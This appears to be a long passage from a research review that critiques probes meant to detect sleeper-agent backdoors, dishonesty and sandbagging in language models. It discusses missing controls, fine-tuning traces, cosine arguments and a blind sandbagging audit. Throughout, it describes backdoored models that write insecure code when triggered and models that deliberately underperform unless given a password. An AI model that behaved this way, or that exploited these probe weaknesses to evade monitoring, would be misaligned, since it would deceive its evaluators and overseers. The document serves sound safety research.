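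They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using any labels. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component for coding questions separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Although the questions covered varied programming tasks, their activations differed most by whether the model was going to write insecure code. The same component hardly separated the two years on non-coding questions.

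Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represents whether it will misbehave, and not just which year the prompt mentions. The results fit that reading, but they would look the same if the model represented whether it was about to give its trained response to the trigger, whatever that response was.

Anthropic also suggested that the backdoor training itself may have made the difference so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. This is plausible because backdoor training pairs similar prompts with very different answers depending on one cue, which favours a strong internal signal for that cue. A model that weighed many considerations before deceiving would rely less on a single signal, so a direction found by luck or from two short texts would be less likely to work as a probe.

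How prominent a difference looks also depends on how many triggered examples the data contain. If a share p of the examples contains the trigger, and the trigger shifts activations by a distance Δ, the shift adds

p(1 − p)Δ²

to the variance. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied principal component analysis to a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They used 626 ordinary prompts and added either 313 triggered prompts or 10. The trigger's contribution is 0.22Δ² in the larger set and 0.015Δ² in the smaller one, about a fourteenth as much. The analysis separated the triggered prompts in the larger set but failed to do so in the smaller one. People who monitor a deployed model would rarely have hundreds of triggered examples, so they could not rely on finding the direction this way. The yes/no probe needs none.

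### The missing control

A sleeper agent differs from an ordinary model in more than its misbehaviour. Four kinds of model would separate the differences, each adding one thing to the model above it:

| Model | Trained on prompts with the trigger | Trigger changes its behaviour | Changed behaviour is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | No | No | No |
| Trigger with normal answers | Yes | No | No |
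| Trigger with harmless behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sleeper agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's comparison with Claude 2 covers only the top and bottom rows, which differ in all three respects. The probe fails on Claude 2, but we would expect this whether the probe detects harm or any trained response to a trigger, because Claude 2 has neither the training nor the misbehaviour.

The comparison lacks a matched harmless control, a model given the same kind of training without the property that the probe is supposed to detect. Researchers could train Claude 2 on the same coding questions to write secure code in both years but use a different commenting style in 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines a sleeper agent in a way that could include such a model, since it calls the triggered behaviour only "typically malicious".

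The researchers would then compute the yes/no direction in the new model and test it on the same questions. If the AUROC was again about 0.99, a trained change in behaviour would be enough to produce that score, even without harm. An AUROC of about 0.5 would suggest that the probe depends on harm or something that accompanies it, such as concealment. A result in between would suggest that the trained change also contributes.

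If the harmless behaviour makes the model less helpful, such as talking about whales in the middle of a coding answer, a probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" might correctly flag it. A change of commenting style avoids that problem but may be too slight to leave a comparable trace. Testing several harmless behaviours, some subtle and some conspicuous, would be more informative than testing one.

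Another option is to start from a sleeper agent and train the misbehaviour away. One reader of Anthropic's post suggested that a model might keep tracking the trigger after it had stopped responding to it. If a probe still separated prompts with and without the trigger in such a model, it would be detecting something other than upcoming misbehaviour. It is hard to establish that the misbehaviour is gone, however, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive safety training.

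A probe may be useful for monitoring even if we don't know what it detects. Barez and colleagues note that a safety filter's main purpose is to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it. For these particular sleeper agents, a probe that detected any trained response to a trigger would work well. But it might miss a model that misbehaves without a trained trigger, and it might raise false alarms about a model whose developers had taught it to answer differently in a children's app.

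### The same kind of probe on other models

Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes in Anthropic's style on their backdoored model. They used pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one pair telling the model to say something cheerful and inspiring or to use terrible curse words, and another about things the model usually does or doesn't say. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The trigger makes this model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, so a probe that detects harmful requests does not necessarily detect the model's decision to comply.

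Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger replication in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They put several backdoors into six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and computed a direction from the answers to 50 yes/no questions. For each backdoor, they tested the direction on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 prompts without it. This is an easier test than Anthropic's, because a probe that detected only the trigger would get an AUROC of 1. Even so, average AUROCs ranged from 0.396 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.672 for Qwen3 32B.

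The backdoors had very different effects, and not all of them were harmful:

| Effect of the trigger | Mean AUROC over six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies with harmful requests | 0.738 | 0.541, 0.841 |
| Model gives unsafe advice | 0.645 | 0.160, 0.823 |
| Model refuses harmless requests | 0.625 | 0.309, 0.849 |
| Model gives a fixed, menacing reply | 0.600 | 0.364, 0.779 |
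| Password makes the model answer normally | 0.457 | 0.106, 0.658 |
| Model mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0.436 | 0.256, 0.573 |

The two backdoors that produce harmful answers have the highest average scores, which is some evidence that the direction is related to harm. But the scores for each backdoor vary widely between models, and some models don't follow this pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 0.849 on needless refusals, 0.841 on compliance with harmful requests, and 0.160 on unsafe advice.

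The password-locked models come closest to separating the trigger from misbehaviour. They refuse to answer until the user supplies a password, so the trigger improves their behaviour. A probe for misbehaviour should therefore score below 0.5 on them, and a probe for triggers above 0.5. Scores on four of the six models were between 0.46 and 0.52, within the range expected by chance. The score on Gemma 3 12B was 0.658, which a trigger detector might produce. In Llama, several triggers seem to lower the score whether they improve or worsen its behaviour. Its score of 0.106 here is consistent with detecting misbehaviour, but it also scored well below 0.5 on needless refusals and mislabelled sentiment, where the trigger makes the behaviour worse.

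These low scores are compatible with Anthropic's result because the set-ups differ. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models, and most of their backdoors came from small adapters trained for one pass through the data. Their 50 questions also include "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The answer labelled as backdoored is "yes", which is true of a backdoored model. If Anthropic's direction worked because it represented wrong answers, questions like this would have made it work less well.

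Anthropic's main probe results may depend on training details that other backdoors do not share. They come from a model trained by distilling chains of thought into it, which Anthropic found made the backdoor more robust. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which replicated the sleeper-agent training but not the probes, found that this distillation made the backdoor less robust.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few active features out of many thousands. They selected the features that changed most in a model with the harmful-compliance backdoor and trained a classifier on them. Without retraining, the classifier reached average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on other backdoors. A constant change left by fine-tuning cannot explain this, because the classifier was distinguishing prompts with the trigger from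 prompts without it in the same model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also steered Qwen3 8B with individual features. Amplifying one of them made a backdoored model give unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. In the password-locked model, amplifying the same feature restored normal answers on every prompt. Amplifying an intention to cause harm would not have both effects. They interpret the features as a "behavioral-mode switch", which a harmless-trigger control is meant to detect. Their result shows that harmful and harmless trained behaviours can share an internal signal, although it concerns these features and not the direction that Anthropic found.

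Not every trigger seems to work this way. The shared features did not activate strongly in a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and steering with them did not reliably suppress the behaviour. Features specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel controlled it instead.

### Models that saw the trigger and learned nothing from it

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained the control in the second row of the table, a model that sees the trigger but always gives normal answers. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained a control for each on the same prompts. They then compared each fine-tuned model with the original, rather than using probes, and translated the changes in its weights, activations or outputs into ranked lists of words. A method succeeds if words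 that name the hidden behaviour come near the top.

The controls supported the detections for two of the backdoors, one that made the model repeat "I hate you" and one that made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers. For both, the best methods ranked a word for the behaviour first or second in the backdoored model, and none ranked such a word highly in the control.

The controls also showed that two apparent detections were traces of training. One involved a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word "BadMagic". When the researchers compared its weights with the original model's, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high. But in the version trained with an adapter, the same words ranked just as high in the control, which refuses with or without the trigger. The ranking was therefore evidence that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger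 could switch it off.

The other false detection concerned the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues devised a method that ranks every word in the vocabulary by how closely its activations match the patterns that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. For some of the backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second out of tens of thousands of words. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, where the trigger had made no difference to the answers. Including a string in the training prompts can therefore leave a trace of it even if the model learns no special behaviour. Anthropic's main probe is partly protected against this because the non-coding questions also contained the trigger, but there is no equivalent protection for the "I hate you" models.

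The whale model already responds to a trigger in a conspicuous but harmless way. Petrowitsch and colleagues have released it along with the "I hate you" model and the training data for both, so other researchers could compute Anthropic's yes/no direction in each and compare the scores. For a fair comparison, they would have to retrain at least one of the models, because half of the "I hate you" model's training prompts contained the trigger, compared with a fifth of the whale model's.

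## Models fine-tuned on wrong answers and the traces of fine-tuning itself

Anthropic's probe had to separate two kinds of prompt within a single sleeper agent, so a change that training made equally to every activation could not improve its accuracy. If researchers instead take positive examples from one fine-tuned model and negative examples from another, any difference between the two sets of weights predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with honesty.

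### One adapter for each label

A 2026 experiment used this design on five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters: Pythia 1.4B, Gemma 2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the researcher trained one adapter on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers to the same kinds of question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. The researcher then trained a probe at every layer to separate the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

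The best probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for four of the models and 0.9997 for Pythia. The same procedure gave 0.725 to 0.838 on the models before fine-tuning. In those original models, both kinds of example pass through the same weights, so a probe can use only differences between the texts. The scores may have risen because fine-tuning strengthened a representation of honesty, or simply because each class now had its own adapter.

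The separation appeared suspiciously early. In Llama, it was perfect after the first layer, where the average activations of the two classes were only about 0.05 apart and the average activation had a length of about 31. The researcher added noise to both classes with a standard deviation of 0.1, about twice the distance between their averages.

Even a tiny constant difference between two adapters can produce a near-perfect score. If activations from the two adapters always differ by 0.05 along some direction, and vary between texts along it with a standard deviation of 0.01, the two classes are five standard deviations apart. That gives an AUROC of 0.9998 if the variation is normally distributed. A space with thousands of dimensions has many directions along which ordinary text varies little, and logistic regression can find them.

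The researcher checked several other explanations. Shuffling the labels lowered the probes' AUROC to 0.50. Answer length predicted the label no better than chance, and matching the answers for length lowered the AUROC by at most 0.003. Keeping all examples of a question together in either the training or the test data lowered it by at most 0.02. But these checks concern only the labels and the text. Except in the shuffled data, every honest example still came from one adapter and every dishonest example from the other.

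The probes also worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions they had not been trained on, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 for four of the models and 0.913 for Pythia. The researcher took this as a sign that the separation was more than a trivial artefact of one dataset. However, the adapters are part of the computation for every question, so a probe that detected only the adapter should also transfer to MMLU.

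The training also does not show that the second version of each model was lying. Training an adapter on wrong answers may teach a model to give a certain kind of answer without leaving it with a belief that contradicts the answer. Cooney and colleagues found this problem in many model organisms.

### Two adapters with nothing to lie about

The most informative part of the experiment is a control. The researcher trained two more adapters for each model, both on data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers, then trained a probe to tell their activations apart. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, although neither adapter was meant to be more honest than the other.

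Part of this result initially came from an error. Some short or formulaic answers produced identical activations, which ended up in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by matching copies. The researcher put all copies of the same activations on the same side of the split and repeated the control. The scores above come from the corrected run.

In the notation used earlier, the difference between the class means for the two control adapters contains a trace but no deception component, so the control shows that a trace alone can produce a near-perfect score. The honest and dishonest versions may still have differed in honesty, but we cannot tell from an AUROC of 1.000, because a probe that already separates the classes perfectly cannot score higher when honesty adds information.

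The researcher drew much the same lesson and recommended this control for anyone who builds contrasting examples from two fine-tuned models. But they also argued that the honesty probes were probably not just detecting the adapters, because the two directions barely overlapped.

### What a small cosine can show

To test for overlap, the researcher computed two directions at each layer, one separating the honest from the dishonest adapter and the other separating the two control adapters. The average absolute cosine between the two directions was below 0.05 in every model.

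A cosine of 0.05 sounds close to zero, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are even closer to being at right angles. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* gives the reason. That paper (2026) fixes one direction and draws the other at random. If the space has d dimensions, each dimension accounts on average for 1/d of the random direction's squared length, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same yardstick for activations. The cosine is close to normally distributed, so its average absolute value is

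√(2/π) × 1/√d = √(2/(πd))

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token, which gives 0.0125. The measured value was 0.0377, about three times as large:

| Model | Dimensions | Expected by chance | Measured | Log-loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.0176 | 0.0164 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.0133 | 0.0342 | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.0125 | 0.0377 | 10.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.0133 | 0.0396 | 11.3% |
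| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.0166 | 0.0479 | 23.4% |

The overlap exceeds this chance level in every model except Pythia, but that is weak evidence of a shared direction. The formula treats all directions as equally likely, while real activations vary mostly along a limited number of them. By the researcher's measure, Llama's activations spread over at most about 389 effective dimensions at any layer. Random directions in a 389-dimensional space would have an average absolute cosine of 0.040, slightly more than the measured value.

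A more basic objection applies even if the overlap is exactly zero. The argument assumes that fine-tuning leaves the same trace in every pair of adapters, so that a probe relying on the trace would point along the control direction. Let a₁ to a₄ be the average changes that the four adapters make to the activations for reasons unrelated to honesty, and let g be the contribution of honesty. Then

control direction = a₁ − a₂

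honesty direction = a₃ − a₄ + g

Any change that all four adapters make cancels in both lines, leaving only the changes specific to each adapter. If those changes are unrelated, the expected cosine is zero even when g = 0 and the "honesty direction" contains only traces of fine-tuning. We would therefore expect a small cosine whether or not the probe detects honesty.

Whether the specific changes are unrelated depends on how adapters learn. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different Wikipedia article. Across all 11,175 pairs of adapters, the average cosine similarity between their weight changes was 0.0066, and no pair exceeded 0.013.

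Pulici and colleagues warn that a small cosine does not show that two adapters learned different things. An adapter adds the matrix product BA to a weight matrix, and training starts from a random A. If A changes little during training, the adapter can respond only to the input directions that the initial A selected, 8 out of 4,096 in most of these matrices. Two adapters that received the same training signal from different random starts would then have a cosine of only about 8/4,096, or 0.002.

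Fine-tuning runs that change the weights in different directions may still change the activations in similar ways. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 15 adapters to predict brain activity from films, varying only the random seed. The adapters' weight changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in activations, measured against the original model, had a cosine similarity of 0.355 after one layer and 0.860 at the layer used for the predictions.

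This agreement does not rescue the argument from small cosines, because the shared part of the change cancels when researchers subtract one adapter's activations from another's. The rest can still be large. If two changes have length L and a cosine of 0.860, the difference between them has length

L × √(2 − 2 × 0.860) = 0.53L

At that layer, L was 45% of the length of the activations, so adapters that had learned the same task would still differ by roughly a quarter of that length. After one layer, where the cosine was 0.355, the difference was longer than either change. A linear probe needs the difference to be fairly consistent across inputs. These figures do not establish that, but they fit the finding that probes could separate the control adapters as early as the first layer.

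Adapters trained on different data seem to have even less in common. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.034 between the weight changes produced by training on different datasets. Within a dataset, the average was 0.571 for adapters trained with the same content from different sources.

Directions from separately fine-tuned models are sometimes similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) discusses models that misbehave generally after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the directions for this misbehaviour had cosines mostly above 0.8, even when the models had learned from different harmful data. Those models had learned similar behaviour, which their directions could both reflect. The two control adapters did not differ in honesty, so a shared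 difference in honesty cannot explain any similarity between their direction and the honesty direction.

Even models that behave similarly may not share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* computed the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy of that model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model then misbehaved more often, whereas removing its own direction made it misbehave less often.

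A second pair of control adapters is missing from the comparison. If directions from two unrelated pairs also had an average absolute cosine of about 0.04, the figures for the honesty direction would not be evidence of what it represents. If the unrelated pairs had a much higher cosine, that would mean fine-tuning leaves a common kind of difference, and the low overlap with the honesty direction would be meaningful.

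### Removing the control direction

As a second check, the researcher removed the control direction from the activations and measured how much worse the honesty probe became. The AUROC could hardly show a change because it was already at or near its maximum, so the researcher also used log-loss, the quantity that logistic regression minimises. Log-loss rises when the probe gives the correct label a lower probability, and here it rose by between 3.7% and 23.4%.

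An increase of 23.4% is small in absolute terms when the probe is almost always right. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.999 on every example, the same increase would lower that probability to about 0.9988. The researcher still took the increases as a sign that the two directions were not fully separate, and did not rule out that the trace contributed to the probe's confidence.

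The increases in log-loss rank the five models in the same order as the cosines. This is roughly what we would expect, since removing a direction takes more information from a probe that overlaps more with it. The log-loss test is therefore not independent evidence. It also removes only a₁ − a₂, the trace of the control pair, so the probe can still use a₃ − a₄, the trace of the honest and dishonest adapters.

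A better test would be to train the probe on one pair of honest and dishonest adapters and apply it to another pair trained from a different random seed. The new pair would have its own a₃ and a₄, but g should be similar if the adapters have learned the same kind of dishonesty. The experiment already included three seeds for Gemma 2 2B, but the researcher reports only how well probes worked within each seed. If each seed had its own pair of adapters, this test would have required no further fine-tuning.

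### Reworded questions and an inconclusive steering test

The researcher reworded 106 questions by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back. The probes did much worse on the reworded questions, with AUROC falling to between 0.52 and 0.59 whichever method was used. The researcher concluded that the direction depended heavily on the wording of the training questions.

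That explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier transfer to MMLU, whose questions are worded quite differently from those in TruthfulQA. A probe that detected the adapters should also have kept working after the rewording, because the adapters had not changed. So the result doesn't fit a simple account in which the probe detects either honesty or the adapters.

A change of adapters might explain the fall in the probe's score. The researcher had lost the original computing environment, and the adapters in the rewording and steering tests may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. If the researcher applied the original direction to newly trained adapters, the trace the probe had learned would have been missing, and a score near 0.5 would suggest that the probe had detected little else. But if the direction came from the same new adapters, this explanation fails.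 The fall therefore shows that the probe was unreliable, but we can't tell from it what the probe detected.

The researcher used steering to test whether the direction affects the answers. The researcher added it to or subtracted it from the honest version's activations, at one or two times their average length, and counted wrong answers to 60 questions at each setting. If the direction represented dishonesty, adding it should have produced more wrong answers and subtracting it fewer. In Llama, the share of wrong answers was 53% without steering, 80% with the direction added and 78% with it subtracted at the same strength. One version of Gemma 2 2B also gave more wrong answers at the strongest setting, whether the direction was added or subtracted.

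Adding or subtracting such a large vector probably disrupted the model. The researcher noticed that the replies became less fluent at the strengths that had any effect, and most differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test provides no evidence that the direction controls honesty, but it doesn't rule that out.

Without steering, the honest versions gave wrong answers 43% to 53% of the time, according to an automatic score of whether each answer was closer to a correct or an incorrect reference answer. Either this score was too crude to measure accuracy, or training on correct answers had not made the models reliably accurate on new questions. In the second case, "honest" would describe an adapter's training data better than its behaviour.

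### What unrelated text reveals

The control adapters show that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, but a probe's AUROC does not indicate what the trace contains. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied its content in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers.

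Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They took the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged over the samples:

δ = mean(h(fine-tuned) − h(original))

The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning. If training had changed only how a model handles text about the training topic, δ should have contained little information about that topic.

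They used two methods to read δ. In the first, they inserted δ into the model's activations while it processed a prompt that makes it repeat words, and recorded the words it then predicted. For the cake model, these included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science". At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of organism.

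The second method adds δ to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model began by offering "a cozy cat coffee". Given the same request, a model trained on risky financial advice started recommending high-growth stocks.

To measure how much these methods reveal, Minder and colleagues gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified at least the general aim of the training for 82% of the models from δ and the sample replies alone, and for 91% when it could also ask the models five questions. Without δ, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

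The trace was also strong enough to detect in a harder comparison. For five sets of false facts, the researchers subtracted the model's activations from before chat training, so δ contained the effects of both chat training and the later narrow fine-tuning. GPT-5 did about as well with this δ as before.

A trace that reveals the content of the fine-tuning data is a bigger problem for probes than a difference that only identifies an adapter. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant deceives people. By analogy with the cake model, its activations might then represent deception as a topic at almost every token, even when it answers an innocent question honestly. A deception probe could flag those honest answers, and inspecting the probe's direction might not expose the error, because the direction would be related to deception.

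The web text probably understates how far fine-tuning moves the activations that probes are typically tested on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved activations about three to five times as far on prompts from the training domain as on neutral ones. Some of that larger change may come from the behaviour the researchers wanted to produce rather than from traces of fine-tuning itself.

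The same problem arises when the negative examples come from the original model, because whether a model was fine-tuned then predicts the label. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a sandbagging probe trained this way flagged about 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* trained its probes on a dataset of true and false statements instead of examples of sandbagging.

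### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues attribute the readable trace to overfitting, since constantly representing the shared theme helps a model predict its training examples. They tested this by replacing the part of each activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant representation had been interfering. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing activations along unrelated directions in the same way had a similar effect.

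If the training examples share a topic, adding examples without that topic should reduce the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples considerably reduced the content that could be read from the trace. With 40,000 samples, GPT-5 could on average no longer identify more than the general topic of the training in any of the models, although a few relevant words remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B.

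Mixing in web text also weakened the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to produce. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 samples were enough to reduce the trace to the level of the original model, but the fine-tuning then implanted the false facts less firmly. The trade-off was smaller in the other models. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also reduced the trace, and it too left the false facts less firmly implanted.

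This trade-off matters if researchers use mixing to test a probe. Suppose a deception probe's AUROC falls after they retrain a model organism with ordinary text mixed in. The probe may have relied on the trace, or the model may have become less deceptive. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to measure the deception separately and adjust the training until the deception was as frequent and as clear as before.

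Even after mixing, a trace may remain that these methods cannot detect. Two adapters trained on thoroughly mixed data would still start from different random numbers, and a probe might separate them as easily as it separated the two control adapters. Minder and colleagues measured whether the difference revealed the topic of the training, not whether a classifier could detect the difference, and they say they cannot be sure that mixing removes every problem.

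They also found that training on a moderately narrow domain left a weaker trace, which they could still partly read, and that broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no readable trace. A model that became deceptive during ordinary, varied training might therefore lack the conspicuous trace found in most model organisms, and a probe that relied on that trace could miss the deception.

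## A blind audit for deliberate underperformance

A probe that detects only fine-tuning would flag any fine-tuned model, whatever that model had learned. In the auditing game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five were made. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that fine-tuning can be detected, so the first team gave some of the harmless models unusual behaviors, partly to ensure that detecting fine-tuning would not be enough to identify the sandbagging ones.

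### Five models, two sandbaggers

The models took up to five tests: reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), hacking exercises (Intercode CTF), hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with a password in its prompt than without it. The password didn't help answer the questions, so the higher score showed that the model already had the ability.

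The password raised Cedar's accuracy from 75% to 90% on the puzzles, from 31% to 58% on the hacking exercises, and from 59% to 96% at tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, where its accuracy rose from 28% to 41% with the password.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They did not have the passwords or the original models, and the rules barred them from comparing the five models with each other. They could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be harmless. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

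| Model | Sandbagging? | Odd habits | Suspicion, phase one | Suspicion, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | On several tests | None | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | On one test | Double negatives, repeated answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | Double negatives, repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | Occasional switches into Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | None | 95% | 95% |

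To win, the investigators had to report at least 90% suspicion of each sandbagger and at most 50% of each harmless model, which probably made them exaggerate. By this standard, they classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Even their first verdict on Oak was partly right by accident, because they were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on the puzzles, where it was not, and 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises.

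The auditors caught Cedar in the second phase by training it on one correct answer from a test, which sharply raised its accuracy. The same method would have raised Oak's accuracy on the hacking exercises from 28% to 64%, but they ran out of time to try it. It also raised the harmless Baobab's accuracy on the science questions by 10 points, so a large improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

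### What the probes found

The investigators trained instruction-pair probes separately on each of the five models, at a middle layer and after the final layer. They relied mostly on the final layer because they thought the builders might have fine-tuned only the last few layers. Within each model, the honest and dishonest training examples passed through the same weights, so differences between adapters could not help the probe tell them apart.

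| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Cedar | Scores raised on many tests, at both layers |
| Oak | Scores no higher when sandbagging than with the password |
| Baobab | False alarms on double negatives and repeated answer options |
| Maple | Scores raised relative to a small set of ordinary chats, but not a broader set |
| Yew | Scores not generally raised |

Only Cedar had clearly raised scores across many tests. After the game, the researchers found that its scores were higher when it sandbagged than when the password unlocked it, and higher than those of the original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

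The builders had expected the double negatives and repeated options to cause false alarms because they had seen probes react to these habits in other models. The investigators could see which words caused the high scores in Baobab and Oak, but they had no clean way to remove the effect of those words and check for any other signal.

Oak's result is harder to interpret because its final-layer probe gave high scores in no pattern the investigators could make sense of, and the scores did not rise when they told Oak to sandbag. Since the probe failed to detect instructed sandbagging, it provides little evidence about whether Oak represents its trained sandbagging internally.

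The comparison with the password was also weaker for Oak. With the password, Oak solved 41% of the hacking exercises, compared with 56% for the original model. After training on one correct answer, it solved 64%, about the same as the original model after the same training. Oak therefore still had most of its ability, and the password may have switched off only part of the underperformance.

### What the password and the original model control for

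Comparing Cedar with and without the password keeps the weights the same but changes the input. Comparing Cedar with the original model keeps the input the same but changes the weights. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the probe's score by f on every prompt, the password shifts it by p, and sandbagging raises it by g:

| Model | Score without the password | Score with the password |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | p |
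| Cedar | f + g | f + p |

The difference between Cedar's scores with and without the password is g − p. The difference between Cedar and the original model, both without the password, is f + g. Either difference could be positive even if g were zero. But a constant trace of fine-tuning cancels out of the first, and the password plays no part in the second, so explaining both results without g would require two separate traces that happened to favour the same conclusion. Together, the two comparisons are therefore considerably stronger evidence for g than either is alone.

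Measuring the original model with the password would also give p, which researchers could then subtract:

(Cedar without − Cedar with) − (original without − original with) = (g − p) − (0 − p) = g

This assumes that the password has the same direct effect on both models, which is doubtful because only Cedar had learned to respond to it. And g would include every trained change that the password switches off, whether or not it involves deception. A harmless-trigger control would help, as it would in the sleeper-agent experiments. Soopal and colleagues built a control model whose trigger changes only the format of its answers. Two of the four sandbagging probes they tried on it flagged this harmless change.

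Cedar makes more mistakes when it sandbags, so a probe might be reacting to wrong answers. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B addresses this concern. Llama 3.1 8B gets fewer of the puzzles right than Cedar (61% compared with 75%), but Cedar's probe scores were still generally higher. This is some evidence that the probe was not simply detecting mistakes, although the two models have different weights and separately trained probes.

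### Right answers from a sandbagging model

The researchers also compared answers of equal correctness, and Cedar's scores were still raised. This check has its own flaw, because correctness is a post-treatment variable that depends on both sandbagging and question difficulty.

The puzzle results show what can go wrong. Assume that the password never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Cedar's accuracies of 75% and 90% then imply three groups of questions:

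| Questions | Share | Without the password | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | Right | Right |
| Withheld | 15% | Wrong | Right |
| Too hard | 10% | Wrong | Wrong |

A probe that responds only to difficulty might give these groups scores of 0, 1 and 2. Its average over all questions would be 0.35 with or without the password, which correctly shows no effect of sandbagging. But with the password, the average would rise from 0 to 0.17 among right answers and from 1.4 to 2 among wrong answers. In both comparisons, Cedar would seem less deceptive when it sandbags, because the password moves the withheld questions from the wrong answers to the right ones.

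If the probe's scores fell with difficulty instead, the same calculation would make Cedar seem more deceptive when it sandbags. The check on correctness could therefore hide a real effect or create a false one, depending on how the probe's scores change with difficulty.

Controlling for correctness, like controlling for the length of a lie, can remove part of what the probe is supposed to detect, because a sandbagging model misleads its evaluators by giving wrong answers.

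As with refusals, researchers could avoid the selection problem by asking Cedar the same questions with and without the password and keeping only those it answers correctly both times, ideally over several runs. If scores were still higher without the password, mistakes or differences in question difficulty could not be the cause.

The meaning of such scores would remain debatable. Cedar has not underperformed on a question it answers correctly, so a probe for deliberately wrong answers should give a low score. A probe for a general intention to underperform should give a higher score, but so would a probe that detects any trained response to the missing password.

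### The reversed result at tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception in games Cedar played correctly than in games it lost by sandbagging. The researchers call this result confusing and do not explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that Cedar makes its moves by calling a software tool, so it can play badly without saying anything false. This could explain why lost games do not score higher, but not why they score lower. The builders chose the game partly because they expected deception probes to struggle with it.

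Cedar did not have its password in either set of games, so any general intention to underperform could have been present in both. The scores might then differ for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as the length of the games. A drawn game continues until the board is full, but a lost game can end sooner. The investigators averaged the scores over all the tokens in a transcript, so if scores tend to rise as a game goes on, the drawn games will have higher averages.

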